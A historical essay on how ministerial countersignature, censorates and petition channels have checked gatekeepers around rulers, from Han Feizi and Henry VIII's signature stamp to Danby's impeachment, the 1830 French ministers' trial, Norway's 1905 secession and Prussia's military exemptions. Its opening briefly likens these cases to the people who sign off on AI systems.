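# Ministerial countersignature, censorates and petition channels as checks on gatekeepers

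## How gatekeepers capture a ruler, and three remedies

A gatekeeper controls a ruler's information, visitors or authenticated orders without holding the ruler's office. Every government of any size has gatekeepers, because no ruler can read every paper, see every visitor or write every order. Other people have to choose which papers and visitors reach the ruler, and draft the orders that go out in the ruler's name. Someone who does this work unwatched for long enough can end up governing in the ruler's place. Some gatekeepers hold a high office with its own duties, while others are favourites whose power rests on the ruler's personal trust.

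States have tried three main remedies: making ministers sign the ruler's orders and answer for them, licensing inspectors to accuse anyone in government, and opening channels through which ordinary subjects could reach the ruler directly. Determined gatekeepers tested all three, and so did rulers who disliked the restraint. The same problem now arises with AI sign-off holders, the people who must approve an AI system before a developer trains it, releases it or lets it act, or who can stop it. They cannot examine everything they approve, so they depend on whoever prepares their reports and carries out their decisions. A sign-off holder whom nobody oversees can also become a gatekeeper.

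### Information, access and authentication

In *The Way of the Ruler*, the third-century BC Chinese philosopher Han Feizi warned that a ruler can be "blocked" in five ways. For example, ministers may shut him out, get control of the state's wealth, or issue orders as they please. Han Feizi advised the ruler to stay unreadable, break up the ministers' cliques, compare what officials did with what they were supposed to do, and punish anyone who acted wilfully. The ruler has to do all of this himself, with whatever knowledge his ministers let through.

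A gatekeeper can capture information (what the ruler knows), access (who can reach the ruler) or authentication (the signature, seal or stamp by which others recognise an order as the ruler's).

Valentinian I, Roman emperor from 364 to 375, had a violent temper, which one of his courtiers managed by controlling what he heard. According to the historian Ammianus Marcellinus, in the *Res Gestae*, when the marshal of the court, Remigius, saw the emperor in a rage, he would hint, among other things, that barbarians were about to break out somewhere, and Valentinian would become frightened and calm down. The effect was probably benign, but false reports would work as well as true ones, since an emperor in his palace has no quick way of telling them apart. A courtier who can calm a ruler with a well-timed report can presumably also alarm one.

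Sejanus, who commanded the imperial guard, sought to control access to the emperor Tiberius. By the mid-20s AD, crowds of callers were coming to Sejanus's house. Turning them away would weaken his influence, but receiving them gave his accusers material. According to the Roman account, he therefore urged Tiberius to leave Rome, praising the pleasures of a quiet life elsewhere. Away from the city, Sejanus would control who saw the emperor, and most letters would pass through his hands because soldiers carried them. He also expected an ageing emperor in retirement to hand over more of the business of government. Tiberius had his own reasons for going. At a recent trial in the Senate, he had heard a witness loudly repeat the insults people used about him in private. He left Rome in AD 26 and never returned.

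Authentication is the least familiar of the three, and Henry VIII of England is a well-documented example. Henry disliked paperwork, and *Henry VIII's Stamp* (Flannigan, 2025) describes the wooden stamps that reproduced his signature on routine documents from early in his reign, including musters for the French campaign of 1513. A member of the royal council probably kept these stamps, for use only when the king was in the room. Control was looser in his last years. From September 1545, officers of the Privy Chamber, his private household staff, operated a "dry stamp" for every document that Henry would earlier have signed himself. The catalogue entry for The National Archives' *Signatures by Stamp, Henry VIII* calls it in effect a fourth royal seal. As a safeguard, the king received a monthly register of everything issued under the stamp, which he signed by hand to approve that month's use.

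The officers also put the stamp on Henry's will. Flannigan's earlier article, *Signed, stamped, and sealed* (2021), explains that the will named sixteen executors to govern while Henry's son was a child and set the order of succession after him. Parliament had given Henry the power to do this by statute, but the act of 1544 called for a will signed with the king's own hand, so some contemporaries doubted that the document carried royal authority. Twenty years later, an envoy of Mary, Queen of Scots, whose family the will disadvantaged, was still bringing up the stamp. Flannigan notes that people suspected for centuries that a court faction had used it for its own ends.

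A gatekeeper who can imitate the ruler's handwriting well enough doesn't need a stamp. Zosimus, in *New History*, tells how Eros, the official who handled the Roman emperor Aurelian's replies, was threatened with punishment for some fault in 275. Eros had long before learned to imitate the emperor's writing. He forged a letter implying that Aurelian meant to put certain guards to death, showed it to them, and persuaded them to kill the emperor first.

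In practice the kinds of capture overlap. Sejanus stood to gain control of both the emperor's letters and his visitors, and Eros could forge a convincing reply because writing the emperor's replies was close to his ordinary job. The distinction still matters because each remedy deals with only part of the problem.

### What each remedy guards

A countersignature is a minister's signature added to that of a head of state. Without it the head of state's act is invalid, and by signing, the minister becomes answerable for the act. This protects authentication, because someone who has obtained the royal stamp or can forge the ruler's handwriting still needs a minister willing to sign in their own name and take the consequences. It does much less to protect the ruler from false information, since a minister can countersign in good faith an order that the ruler gave only because a courtier had lied.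 It also works only if people know to look for the second signature, so it would have saved Aurelian only if his guards had checked for one.

In China and Korea, a censorate was an agency of officials, called censors, whose job was to accuse wrongdoers and criticise policy. It was meant to let the ruler hear about a minister's misconduct from someone other than the minister or the minister's friends. A censor could submit a written accusation, known as a censorial impeachment, and could also criticise the ruler's own conduct, which was called remonstrance. But only the ruler could act on an accusation, so a censorate offered little protection when the ruler favoured the accused.

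A petition channel is any recognised route by which a subject can put a complaint before the ruler or a legislature. People robbed by a corrupt official usually know more about the theft than the court does, and they are the people the official is least likely to let into the palace. A channel therefore helps only if it bypasses the gatekeeper. Sejanus's soldiers carried the post to Tiberius, so an appeal sent that way would probably not have reached him.

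### The Belgian rule

Belgium provides a particularly clear model of countersignature. Most of the men who wrote the 1831 constitution wanted a republic, but they settled for a king because they feared that the European powers would not otherwise recognise the new state. They therefore gave him little power to act alone. Under Article 106 of the current text (Constitute Project, *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*), a royal act has no legal effect until a minister countersigns it and so takes responsibility for it.

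Several other articles make it hard for a minister to escape responsibility. The king is inviolable, so nobody can pursue him for the act, and his ministers are accountable to the House of Representatives. A minister cannot use the king's written or spoken order as a defence. The king also cannot promise a pardon in advance, since he may pardon a convicted minister only if the House asks him to. A minister asked to sign a dubious decree therefore faces a personal risk that the king cannot remove, which gives the minister a reason to refuse.

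Countersignature has a weak point when ministers are appointed, because the decrees by which the king appoints and dismisses them also need a countersignature. *Constitutional Functions of the Monarchy* (Hazell, Krunke and colleagues) explains that, by custom, the outgoing prime minister countersigns the successor's appointment and the successor countersigns the predecessor's resignation. The custom is not binding, so in a deadlock the king would need only one willing person. He could lawfully name a new prime minister who would countersign both documents, including his or her own appointment. But the new prime minister must then win a vote of confidence in the House, so the check depends on the House as much as on the signature.

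For more than a century, the rule was also narrower in practice than on paper. The first king, Leopold I, treated foreign policy as his own responsibility and countersignature there as a formality. Until the end of the Second World War, the king's command of the army counted as a personal power that needed no minister's signature, and Leopold II, Albert and Leopold III all used it while consulting the government very little. The dispute over Leopold III's choices in 1940, and a committee that reported in 1949, ended the exception.

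### When the check becomes the gate

Modern Belgium is the opposite case. *Day-to-Day Political Functions of the Monarchy*, by Hazell, Bovend'Eert and colleagues, reports that the king's constitutional powers now belong in practice to the government, and that he most often learns from the media about decisions that need his signature. European monarchs sign hundreds of documents a week, with little or no choice. When King Baudouin refused on grounds of conscience to sign a bill permitting abortion in 1990, the prime minister's office found a way to enact it without him. The ministers declared him unable to reign, under an article used only once before, when the Germans held Leopold III prisoner. They gave assent in his place on 3 April, and parliament restored him two days later.

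Throughout the history of all three remedies, a check on the gatekeeper could become a check on the ruler, and whoever held the check could become the next gatekeeper. If the king needs a minister's signature, the minister controls what goes out in the king's name. An inspector who may accuse anyone can ruin an honest rival as easily as a corrupt one, and the clerk who opens the petitions decides which of them the ruler sees. In Belgium most people would call the ministers' control over the king democracy working as it should, because the ministers answer to an elected House. Where the holders of the check answer to nobody, or only to each other, it is hard to see what the ruler has gained by exchanging one gatekeeper for another.

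Another limit of countersignature is that it establishes who will answer for a decision, but not who made it. Conversations between the Belgian king and his ministers are secret, so outsiders cannot know how much of a decree was the king's own idea. The secrecy protects his neutrality, but Hazell and colleagues point out that it may also allow him to play politics unseen.

### Four questions and the possible outcomes

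The same four questions can be put to every case, whether the check is a signature, an accusation or a petition:

- Who appoints and dismisses the checker?
- Does the check reach the ruler, or the public, without passing through the gatekeeper?
- What happens to the person who uses it?
- What must follow when someone uses it?

Henry VIII's monthly registers look weak because of the route by which information reached him. If the officers who worked the stamp also supplied the entries, as seems likely, Henry could catch a misuse only when those responsible had written it down. The Belgian rule does better. The king appoints the minister, but the House can bring the government down by voting for a successor to the prime minister. It can also summon ministers and hear from them in person, without going through the palace. A minister who refuses to sign may well lose the post, though the king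 needs another minister's signature to dismiss them. A refusal automatically leaves the act without effect, whereas accusations and petitions achieve nothing until somebody in power reads them and decides to act.

The best outcome is usually that the check blocks the act, so that the order never takes effect or officials withdraw it before it does harm. Sometimes the act goes through but the gatekeeper is dismissed, exiled or executed. In other cases the signer is punished later, which may deter the next minister but comes too late for anyone the order hurt.

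The failures are more varied. A check is ignored when someone uses it properly and nothing happens. Valentinian did something similar without any gatekeeper's help. The *Res Gestae* records that when he learned that judges he had promoted were behaving cruelly, he compared them to famously upright men of the past, and often wrote to urge them to punish even light offences severely. A check is captured when it keeps operating but serves the gatekeeper, or a ruler who wants to use it against ministers. It is abolished when the ruler or the gatekeeper ends it or lets it lapse. Capture is much harder to detect than abolition, because a captured censorate still produces accusations and a captured petition office still accepts complaints.

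## Making advisers sign: England, France and Norway

English politicians arrived at ministerial responsibility, which is half of the Belgian rule, long before 1831 and without requiring ministers to sign. In 1678 the House of Commons set out to punish a minister for letters the king had personally approved, and had to decide whether the king's approval made any difference.

### Danby's letters

Thomas Osborne, Earl of Danby, was Lord High Treasurer and the leading minister of Charles II. On 20 March 1678 Charles assented to an act raising money for a war with France. Five days later Danby wrote to Ralph Montagu, the ambassador in Paris, that Charles expected Louis XIV to pay him six million livres a year (about £300,000) for three years if the two sides agreed on peace. Danby explained that it would be two or three years before Charles could hope for a Parliament in the mood to grant him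 anything. He told Montagu to keep the payment secret from the secretary of state, whose department handled France. Charles added a note under Danby's text, "This Letter is writ by my Order", and his initials.

This was a countersignature turned upside down, with the king vouching for the minister. Danby presumably wanted it as insurance.

Danby needed it because Montagu turned on him. Charles had dismissed Montagu from the embassy that summer, and the French, who disliked Danby, had secretly promised Montagu money if he brought him down. Montagu won a seat in the Commons. On 19 December the government seized his papers, officially because he had held private meetings with the pope's envoy, but it missed the important letters. According to *Debates in 1678*, in Grey's Debates, compiled by the member Anchitell Grey, Montagu had kept them in a separate box. Members fetched it, discovered that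 the key was inside the cabinets the government had taken, and sent for a smith to break the lock. The Speaker read two of Danby's letters aloud. After a procedural vote of 179 to 116, the House resolved that they gave grounds for impeaching Danby.

Impeachment is the trial of a minister by a legislature. In England the Commons brought the accusation and the House of Lords judged it. Grey's Debates shows that Danby's friends had a decent case when the Commons debated the charges two days later. Sir Charles Wheeler asked how a man could usurp royal power by obeying it. Sir John Bramstone objected that the House was using the part of the letter that hurt Danby and ignoring the part that helped him. Sir George Downing, who had served abroad, recalled that ministers had often passed the king's wishes to ambassadors without special authority.

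Henry Powle replied that Danby's patent as treasurer gave him charge of the treasury but no role in foreign affairs. Only authority under the king's seal could entitle anyone to negotiate with a foreign power, so a spoken order was not enough. Edward Vaughan argued that people could know the king's will only from his public declarations, and in the act of 20 March he had declared for war. The solicitor general, Sir Francis Winnington, said nobody could imagine the king giving private instructions against his own act, and that Danby could in any case plead the command at his trial.

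Vaughan and Winnington were asking the House to disbelieve a note in the king's handwriting. Powle's argument was better because it held even if the note was genuine. A private letter with the king's initials bypasses the several offices that a commission under seal passes through, so officials there have no chance to learn of it and object.

Powle had also complained, on the first day, that ministers used to answer for the bad acts of government but "now they put them all upon the King". No court could try the king, so if ministers could escape blame by citing his orders, nobody would answer for anything done in his name. Danby's case produced the principle that the king's order does not excuse the minister who carries it out.

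On 23 December the Commons sent the Lords six articles, which *House of Lords Journal Volume 13* prints in full. The first accused Danby of taking royal power for himself by dealing with foreign princes and instructing ambassadors without telling the secretaries of state or the rest of the council. The others charged him, among other things, with planning a standing army, trying to prevent Parliaments from meeting, spending £231,602 in two years on unnecessary pensions and secret services, and hiding the "Popish Plot", a supposed Catholic conspiracy to kill the king that most of the country then believed in. It was doubtful whether any of this was treason. Several lawyers in the Commons thought it was not, and members voted 179 to 144 to keep the word "traiterous" in the first article. The Lords would not even make Danby leave the chamber, although eighteen peers recorded their dissent.

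### The pardon

Charles dissolved Parliament in January 1679 and, before the next one met, gave Danby a pardon dated 1 March. On 22 March he summoned the Commons and told them about it in person. *Debates in 1679*, in Grey's Debates, records his admission that "the Letters were written by my order". He said he had dismissed Danby from his court and councils, and that he would grant the pardon again "ten times over" if it had any defect.

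A pardon normally went through the office of a secretary of state, the signet and the privy seal before reaching the Great Seal. Each stage gave somebody a chance to object. A Commons committee visited all these offices and reported, in *House of Commons Journal Volume 9*, that none of them had any record of Danby's pardon. The Lord Privy Seal said that he first heard of it when the king mentioned it in the House of Lords, and that he would have thought very carefully before passing it.

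The Lord Chancellor, who kept the Great Seal, told the committee that Danby had brought him the document and asked for complete privacy. The chancellor advised him, by letter and again in person, to send it by the regular route, but Danby answered that the king was resolved to do it privately. Charles then ordered the chancellor to bring the seal to Whitehall, had someone take it out of its bag, signed the parchment at the top, and told the man who usually carried the purse to apply the seal. The chancellor said that he had no power to prevent this and did not consider the seal to be in his custody when it was applied.

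The worry with Henry VIII's dry stamp was that officers might act without the king, but here the king acted without his officers, and the seal proved as weak a safeguard as the stamp. England had a keeper to control the seal, the most important mark of royal authority, but it was a physical object that Charles could take out of its bag. He could not have taken the chancellor's signature in the same way, which is a large part of the case for requiring a signature as well as a seal.

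Members disagreed about the law. Serjeant Maynard, a senior barrister, thought that a pardon discharged Danby, though Parliament could annul it. Sir Charles Harbord accepted that departing ministers often received pardons, but asked whether any king had ever given one after an impeachment had begun. Winnington argued that the king could pardon only wrongs against himself, and that no royal pardon could stop a son's private prosecution for the killing of his father. He implied that the Commons were in the son's position. Vaughan disliked the idea that a minister called to account for high offences might advise his own pardon.

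Danby pleaded the pardon before the Lords on 25 April. The Journal of the House of Lords records that he knelt at the bar and handed in his answer on parchment. On 5 May, according to the Journal of the House of Commons, the Commons resolved without dissent that the pardon was "illegal and void", and the whole House went to the Lords to demand judgment.

William Blackstone, in *Commentaries* (1769), records two reasons they gave. The first was that nobody had ever received a pardon while an impeachment was pending. This is a weak argument, since every precedent begins with a first case. The second was that if a pardon could stop an impeachment, nobody would bother to bring one, and the government would lose its chief protection. This seems right, because a king who shared in a minister's offence would always have a reason to pardon him, and the defence would therefore be available in the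 cases where impeachment was most needed.

Parliament eventually put the rule into statute in the Act of Settlement of 1701, but Blackstone notes that the king could still pardon someone after the trial. Six lords were condemned for their part in the rebellion of 1715, and three of them later received pardons. The rule therefore protects the inquiry and the verdict but not the sentence. Belgium's rule is stricter because the House must first ask for the pardon.

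The Lords never gave judgment on Danby. Charles dissolved that Parliament too, and Danby stayed in the Tower without trial until 1684, about five years in all. He returned to high office under William III. His imprisonment was a real punishment, but without a verdict the principle remained a claim by one House that the other had not accepted.

### The clause that never came into force

Twenty years after Danby's fall, William III also conducted secret diplomacy, negotiating two treaties with Louis XIV, in 1698 and 1700, to divide the Spanish empire. He relied mainly on Dutch confidants and told very few English ministers. His chancellor, Lord Somers, put the Great Seal on a commission that left the negotiators' names blank. In 1701 the Commons impeached Somers and three others, but it was hard to show who had advised what, and the cases collapsed in the Lords.

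In the same months Parliament was settling who would inherit the throne if William and his successor Anne left no children. It chose the German house of Hanover and attached conditions. One was aimed at the small circle of advisers that had formed around the king outside the Privy Council, the formal body of royal advisers. The *Act of Settlement* required business that properly belonged to the Privy Council to be done there, and every resolution to be "signed by such of the Privy Council as shall advise and consent". Another condition, fairly clearly written with particular people in mind, barred anyone born abroad from the council unless their parents were English.

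The clause is close to countersignature, but unlike the Belgian rule it does not make an unsigned resolution invalid. It also applies only to matters that belong to the council "by the laws and customs of this Realm", which leaves a secretive king some room to argue about which matters those are. Parliament had apparently learned from both Danby and Somers, and the clause's main use would have been as evidence. The Commons would have had a list of names, and under the rule against pleading a pardon the king could not have stopped them from using it.

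The clause was to take effect only when the Hanoverian succession did, after the deaths of William and Anne. Parliament repealed it before Anne died in 1714. The official text of the *Act of Settlement*, as it stood in 2010, has a gap where the clause used to be, with a note citing the repeal by section 27 of an act of Anne's reign, 4 & 5 Anne, chapter 20, which received royal assent in March 1706. The *Act of Settlement* is officially dated 1700 because statutes then took their date from the opening of the session, in this case February 1701, which the English calendar of the time still counted as 1700. The signing rule was therefore on the statute book for less than five years and never bound anyone. The ban on pleading a pardon is still part of the law.

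Parliament probably repealed the clause because ministers expected it to deter councillors from giving advice. Few would speak freely if their signed opinions could be used to impeach them later. Real decisions had also moved to a smaller group of ministers, the emerging cabinet, and the clause would have forced those decisions back into a large council prone to leaks. Torrance (2023), in *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice*, a briefing for the House of Commons, says Parliament repealed it because many privy councillors had stopped offering advice. That can't be quite right as stated, because the clause had not yet taken effect.

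The purpose of the repealing act supports the same conclusion. Heraldica's *Regency Acts, 1706 to 1953* reproduces the version Parliament re-enacted after the union with Scotland. The act kept the Privy Council and the great officers in place for six months after the queen's death, let them keep using her seals, and made it treason for a councillor to refuse to proclaim the Protestant heir. Seven officers would govern until the new ruler arrived from abroad. People planning such a delicate handover had good reason to want councillors who would act quickly and not be nervous about signing.

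Britain later made ministers answerable without reviving the clause. In 1807 Lord Erskine told the House of Lords that the king could not act except on advice, and that "he who holds office, sanctions what is done, from whatever source it may proceed". On this view ministers are answerable because they hold office, whether or not they sign. Britain still uses countersignatures on some documents. Torrance describes royal warrants that the submitting minister must sign, followed by the Lord Chancellor. If the justice secretary submits the warrant and is also Lord Chancellor, the same person signs twice, which does no harm to the record but provides no independent check.

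### Seven signatures in July

France tested countersignature more severely. The Charter of 1814, the constitution under which the Bourbon kings returned after Napoleon, declared the king inviolable and his ministers responsible. By established practice, a minister also signed each royal ordinance. The Chamber of Deputies could accuse ministers before the Chamber of Peers, but only for treason or corrupt extortion. The legislature never passed the law supposed to define those offences.

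Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-born writer who became a leading liberal deputy, gave the best account of what the minister's signature was for. In *Principles of Politics* (1815) he separated royal power from ministerial power. Ministers governed, while the king was a neutral power who could dismiss a ministry or dissolve an assembly that had gone wrong. The king could be inviolable because his ministers made the active decisions. A minister who signed was therefore making a decision of his own, and could not claim that he had only recorded the king's.

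Constant thought that ministerial responsibility served to take power away from guilty ministers and to keep the public in the habit of examining what ministers did. He expected accusations to be fairly common, convictions rare and punishments almost unknown. He also held junior officials responsible. He thought a soldier or clerk who received a plainly illegal order had to use his own judgment, because otherwise a single bad minister could command the whole apparatus of government.

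The theory depends on the king being willing to stay neutral, and Charles X, who came to the throne in 1824, was not. In August 1829 he formed a ministry around Prince Jules de Polignac, an old friend with little support among the deputies. In March 1830, 221 deputies voted to tell the king in an address that his ministers did not have the country's confidence. Charles dissolved the chamber, and the voters elected an even larger opposition.

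On 25 July 1830 Charles X signed the July Ordinances, decrees that suspended the freedom of the press, dissolved the new chamber before it had met, changed the electoral law to exclude many voters, and called elections under the new rules. Seven ministers signed with him, so the ordinances had the signatures they required.

The requirement failed because Charles had already replaced the ministers who might have refused. Courvoisier at justice and Chabrol at finance had resigned in May because they would not follow him towards rule by decree. Within days he had brought in men more willing to go along, so the resignations changed only who signed. The education minister, Guernon-Ranville, argued against the ordinances in council and then signed them. Loyalty and legal cover probably both played a large part in the ministers' decision to sign. Article 14 of the Charter let the king make ordinances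 necessary for "the safety of the State", and the ministers read these words as permission to set aside the rest of the document.

Resistance from people lower down stopped the ordinances. Journalists published a protest and printed without permission. On 28 July a commercial court in Paris ordered a printer to go on producing a newspaper, ruling that an ordinance contrary to the Charter bound nobody. Events so far supported Constant's point about junior officials more than his point about ministers. By then Parisians were fighting the army in the streets, and some of the troops changed sides. Charles withdrew the ordinances after three days of fighting, too late to save his throne. He abdicated on 2 August, by which time roughly a thousand people had died.

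### The ministers on trial

Louis-Philippe's new regime did have the names of the seven ministers who had signed. Three had escaped abroad. The authorities caught Polignac, Peyronnet (interior), Chantelauze (justice) and Guernon-Ranville, and the deputies accused them of treason. The charges were abusing their power to falsify elections and deprive citizens of their civic rights, changing the country's institutions arbitrarily and by violence, plotting against the security of the state, and stirring up civil war. The trial before the Chamber of Peers began on 15 December 1830, a week after Constant died.

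Polignac's counsel was Martignac, the moderate minister he had replaced in 1829. The defence relied on Article 14, and on the lack of any law that defined treason by a minister or fixed a penalty for it. It also appealed to the theory of ministerial responsibility, under which ministers answered for the king's acts because the king was inviolable. It argued that the nation had not treated Charles as inviolable, since it had driven him out with his whole family, and that having punished the king, it could not also punish the ministers in his place.

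The argument is clever, but it treats the minister as a mere substitute for the king. In Constant's view, the ministers had made their own decisions, and Charles's exile did not cancel them. The peers took a similar view. On 21 December they found that the four had countersigned ordinances that violated the Charter. They held that the king's personal will might have influenced the ministers but could not free them from legal responsibility. The English Commons had demanded such a ruling against Danby in 1679 but never obtained it.

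The sentences were harder to justify in law. The peers admitted that no statute set a punishment for this kind of treason, so they chose one themselves. They sentenced all four to life in prison, and Polignac also to "civil death", the loss of all legal rights. Crowds in Paris had been calling for executions, and the government hurried the prisoners out of the city before the result was known. By the end of 1836 it had released them all, Polignac on condition that he left the country.

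Six years in a fortress is a serious penalty, but such punishment reaches only signers whose side loses, so a minister deciding whether to sign would have given it little weight. Polignac expected the ordinances to succeed. If they had, he would have faced a censored press and a chamber elected under his own rules, and no one would have put him on trial.

### Norway refuses

Norway had its own constitution, parliament and government, but since 1814 it had shared a king with Sweden. It also shared a diplomatic and consular service, which Swedes ran. Norway had a large merchant fleet and its own trading interests, so many Norwegians wanted separate consuls. By 1905 the dispute had become a test of whether Norway was an equal partner.

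The Norwegian constitution required a minister to countersign the king's orders. It also required any minister who thought a royal decision broke the law to protest and have the protest entered in the minutes. Ministers who stayed silent shared responsibility for the decision.

Norwegian ministers in 1905 remembered that helping King Oscar II with a veto could get them removed from office. In 1884 the court of impeachment had removed the prime minister, Christian Selmer, and most of his colleagues for their part in royal vetoes. Oscar then tried a ministry under Christian Schweigaard, which lasted less than three months. After that he had to appoint the leader of the parliamentary opposition.

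In May 1905 the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, unanimously passed a law creating a separate consular service. On 27 May Oscar met the Norwegian ministers attached to him in Stockholm and refused his assent. They protested and declined to countersign the refusal. Prime Minister Christian Michelsen and his whole government then offered their resignation. Oscar would not accept it, stating for the minutes that it was clear to him that no other government could now be formed.

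He may have meant this as a way of keeping his ministers at their posts. Michelsen used it as the missing step in a legal argument. On 7 June the ministers told the Storting that they had laid down their offices, and the Storting, again unanimously, adopted a resolution that ran roughly as follows:

1. The constitution requires the king to govern through a council of ministers.
2. All the ministers have resigned, and the king has declared himself unable to provide others.
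3. The constitutional royal power has therefore ceased to function.
4. The union with Sweden consists in having a common king, so it has ended because he no longer functions as king of Norway.

The Storting then authorised the ministers who had just resigned to continue as the government, and mentioned the end of the union in a subordinate clause, presenting it as only a consequence.

Oscar protested, with some justification, that he had only used the veto the constitution gave him. Under a rival reading of countersignature, the minister's signature only certified that the king had made a decision, so a minister had to sign even if he disliked the decision. If that reading was correct, the ministers had broken the constitution. The third step in the Storting's argument also doesn't follow, because a king who can't find ministers in late May might find some in July. No court ever ruled on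 these questions. Norwegian voters backed the dissolution in August by 368,208 to 184. Sweden negotiated instead of fighting, and recognised the separation in October.

The ministers' refusal to sign had less effect in strict law than people often suppose. Oscar had withheld assent from the consular bill, and a missing countersignature on a refusal does not turn a bill into law, so the bill was no more in force on 28 May than on 26 May. The ministers were really withholding their continued service as a government, and the signature was the occasion for it.

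### When a refusal holds

A signature blocks an act only if the person asked for it can refuse and the ruler can find no willing replacement able to govern. Otherwise it only identifies someone to punish afterwards. In England, the first condition was not met for Danby's pardon, because when the chancellor objected, Charles used the seal himself. In France, ministers could refuse, and two had, but others took their places. Of the three countries, only Norway met both conditions.

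As in Belgium, the outcome depended mainly on whether an assembly could make it impossible for replacement ministers to govern, and little on the wording of the rule. Torrance quotes the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, who wrote that the British king had to take his ministers' advice "unless he could find another set of ministers who could keep a majority". Queen Anne issued the last British veto in 1708, when she refused a bill to arm the Scottish militia. Hazell and colleagues record that she did so on her ministers' advice, so she had no ministerial refusal to overcome.

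A ministry without a majority can do a lot of damage before its lack of support stops it. Polignac governed for almost a year despite the chamber's opposition. A ruler who needs a replacement minister only long enough to sign one irreversible order is in a much stronger position than one who needs a government that can pass a budget.

Conditions in Norway were also unusually favourable. The Storting was unanimous, the king lived in another country, and the quarrel set the nation against a foreign partner, so anyone willing to serve as a replacement would have looked like a traitor as well as an opportunist. In an ordinary party dispute, some ambitious politician would probably have agreed to serve.

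Punishing advisers after the fact can also help block later acts, though. The convictions of 1884 came too late to prevent the vetoes they punished, but they must have made it easier for ministers to refuse in 1905 and harder to recruit anyone else. Such deterrence isn't reliable. Somers, a lawyer who knew all about Danby's case, still sealed a blank commission when William asked. The difference may be that Danby's case never reached a verdict and he later became a duke, whereas Norway's court had convicted ministers.

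### Kings or favourites?

These cases seem to show a remedy against kings, but the original problem was the people around them. Charles II wanted the French money, Charles X wanted the ordinances, and Oscar II wanted his veto. Nobody had deceived them or forged their orders. Danby may even have been the wrong target, punished for carrying out the king's policy. One of his defenders told the Commons that Danby had always opposed France, and historians generally agree that the policy in the letters was more the king's than his.

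Much of this is true, but the English Commons did think they were dealing with a gatekeeper. In their first article, they accused Danby of withholding information from the secretaries and the council. Powle compared him to the Despensers, the favourites of Edward II, whom Parliament had banished for taking over the management of all affairs. The signing clause of 1701 was aimed at favourites. Polignac, too, owed his position almost entirely to the king's affection.

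Countersignature works on favourites indirectly. A favourite must either take office and risk a trial, or persuade someone else to run that risk for him. Erskine's phrase "from whatever source it may proceed" makes ministers answer for the favourite's ideas as well as their own, which gives them a motive to watch the court. In 1839 Sir Robert Peel refused to form a government unless Queen Victoria replaced some of the ladies of her household, who were connected with his opponents. He had no evidence that the ladies had done any harm, but he objected to taking responsibility for a queen whose daily company he could not influence. Victoria refused to replace them, and her previous prime minister, Lord Melbourne, stayed on.

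Countersignature works as a check only if every royal order requires it. A favourite can bypass ministers by using any class of royal command that doesn't need a minister's signature, and the Norwegian constitution left one such class by exempting matters of military command.

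## Armies exempt from the minister's signature: Germany and Japan

Prussia adopted the Belgian rule almost word for word in its constitution of 1850. Article 44 made the king's ministers responsible and required one of them to countersign every act of government by the king. Article 46 gave the king supreme command of the army. The constitution left unclear whether an order to the army was an act of government. If it was, appointing a general required a minister's signature; otherwise, the king could run the most powerful institution in the state alone, or with whoever had influence over him.

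Ministerial responsibility in Prussia was also weaker than the constitution suggested. Article 61 let parliament accuse ministers before the highest court, but it left the details to a later law, which needed the king's consent. Leipzig University's *Die revidierte Verfassung des preußischen Staats vom 31. Januar 1850* notes that this law was never passed and that impeachment stayed unenforceable. A Prussian minister who signed something unconstitutional therefore risked much less than a Belgian one.

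### The order of 1861

William I, regent from 1858 and king from January 1861, considered the army his own business. His war minister, Eduard von Bonin, disagreed with him and was slow to act on his plan to reorganise the army. William dismissed Bonin on 3 December 1859 and explained the plan in detail to the other ministers the same day (Paetau 2001, *Die Protokolle des Preußischen Staatsministeriums 1817–1934/38*, an edition of the Prussian ministry's minutes). The new war minister, Albrecht von Roon, supported the plan.

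Parliament was harder to replace, and it approved the army's funding every year. The liberals hoped to use this power to bring the king's direct dealings with his officers under the constitution. William refused any new limit. Edwin von Manteuffel, the head of his military cabinet, encouraged him and raised the threat of a coup.

On 18 January 1861, about two weeks after becoming king, William exempted army orders, and his decisions on military service and officers' careers, from countersignature. The war minister would still sign orders that affected the budget. William did not ask parliament to amend the constitution. He treated command as separate from government, which is a possible reading of the two articles but one that suited him very well. The exemption applied even to peacetime decisions such as the promotion of a colonel.

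The budget did not constrain him either. From 1862 the government, now under Otto von Bismarck, spent without a lawful budget. Parliament approved the spending retrospectively in September 1866, after the army had beaten Austria.

### Who moved into the exempt space

The military cabinet handled officers' appointments, promotions and dismissals for the king. It had begun as the personnel department of the War Ministry, whose minister had to face parliament. Once its orders no longer needed his signature, he had little control over it, and in 1883 it left the ministry. Its chief saw the king several times a week, answered only to him, and prepared the papers that decided every officer's career. The war minister was a general, so the office he was supposed to supervise influenced his career too.

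Other officers also gained direct access to the king. From 1866 the chief of the general staff, which planned and directed campaigns, could send orders straight to the troops in wartime, and from 1883 he could report to the king without going through the war minister. Corps commanders had the right of audience as well. Under William II, who came to the throne in 1888, several dozen officers could bring matters directly to him.

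William I succeeded in keeping parliament away from his army. But no ruler can know thousands of officers personally, so the power he kept from ministers largely passed to the people who drew up his lists of officers. Unlike a minister, the chief of the military cabinet did not have to sign decisions and defend them.

The consequences became public in late 1913, when soldiers in the Alsatian town of Zabern arrested civilians without authority. The German parliament, the Reichstag, passed a vote of no confidence in the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, by 293 to 54. He had not ordered the arrests and had no command over the soldiers, but he defended the army. He stayed in office because only the emperor could dismiss him.

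### Bismarck guards the door

Civilian ministers had less freedom to see the king. A cabinet order of 8 September 1852 required them to consult the minister-president, the head of the Prussian ministry, before any important measure. He forwarded their written reports to the king with his comments. A minister who wanted to speak to the king had to tell the minister-president early enough for him to attend. The order exempted the war minister's regular audiences with the king.

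By 1890 Bismarck was chancellor of the German Empire and had been minister-president for most of the past 28 years. He spent much of his time on his country estates. When other ministers began discussing policy with William II directly, Bismarck reminded them of the old order. At a bad-tempered meeting on 15 March, William told him to draft a decree annulling it.

Three days later, in *Bismarck's Letter of Resignation*, Bismarck refused to countersign the repeal. He argued that an absolute monarchy had no need for such an order, but that parliament and the public now held the minister-president responsible for the whole cabinet's policy. If each minister could get instructions from the king without first reaching an understanding with his colleagues, nobody could answer for the result. He added that all his colleagues agreed, and that any successor would need the order even more than he did.

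This is a good argument, and it applies just as well to generals as to ministers. Yet the order also made Bismarck a gatekeeper. A minister who thought the chancellor was misleading the emperor would have had to report this in writing through Bismarck, or say it with Bismarck in the room. William already suspected that Bismarck was keeping information from him. He had just returned reports from the German consul in Kiev with an angry note complaining that he should have heard about Russian troop movements long before.

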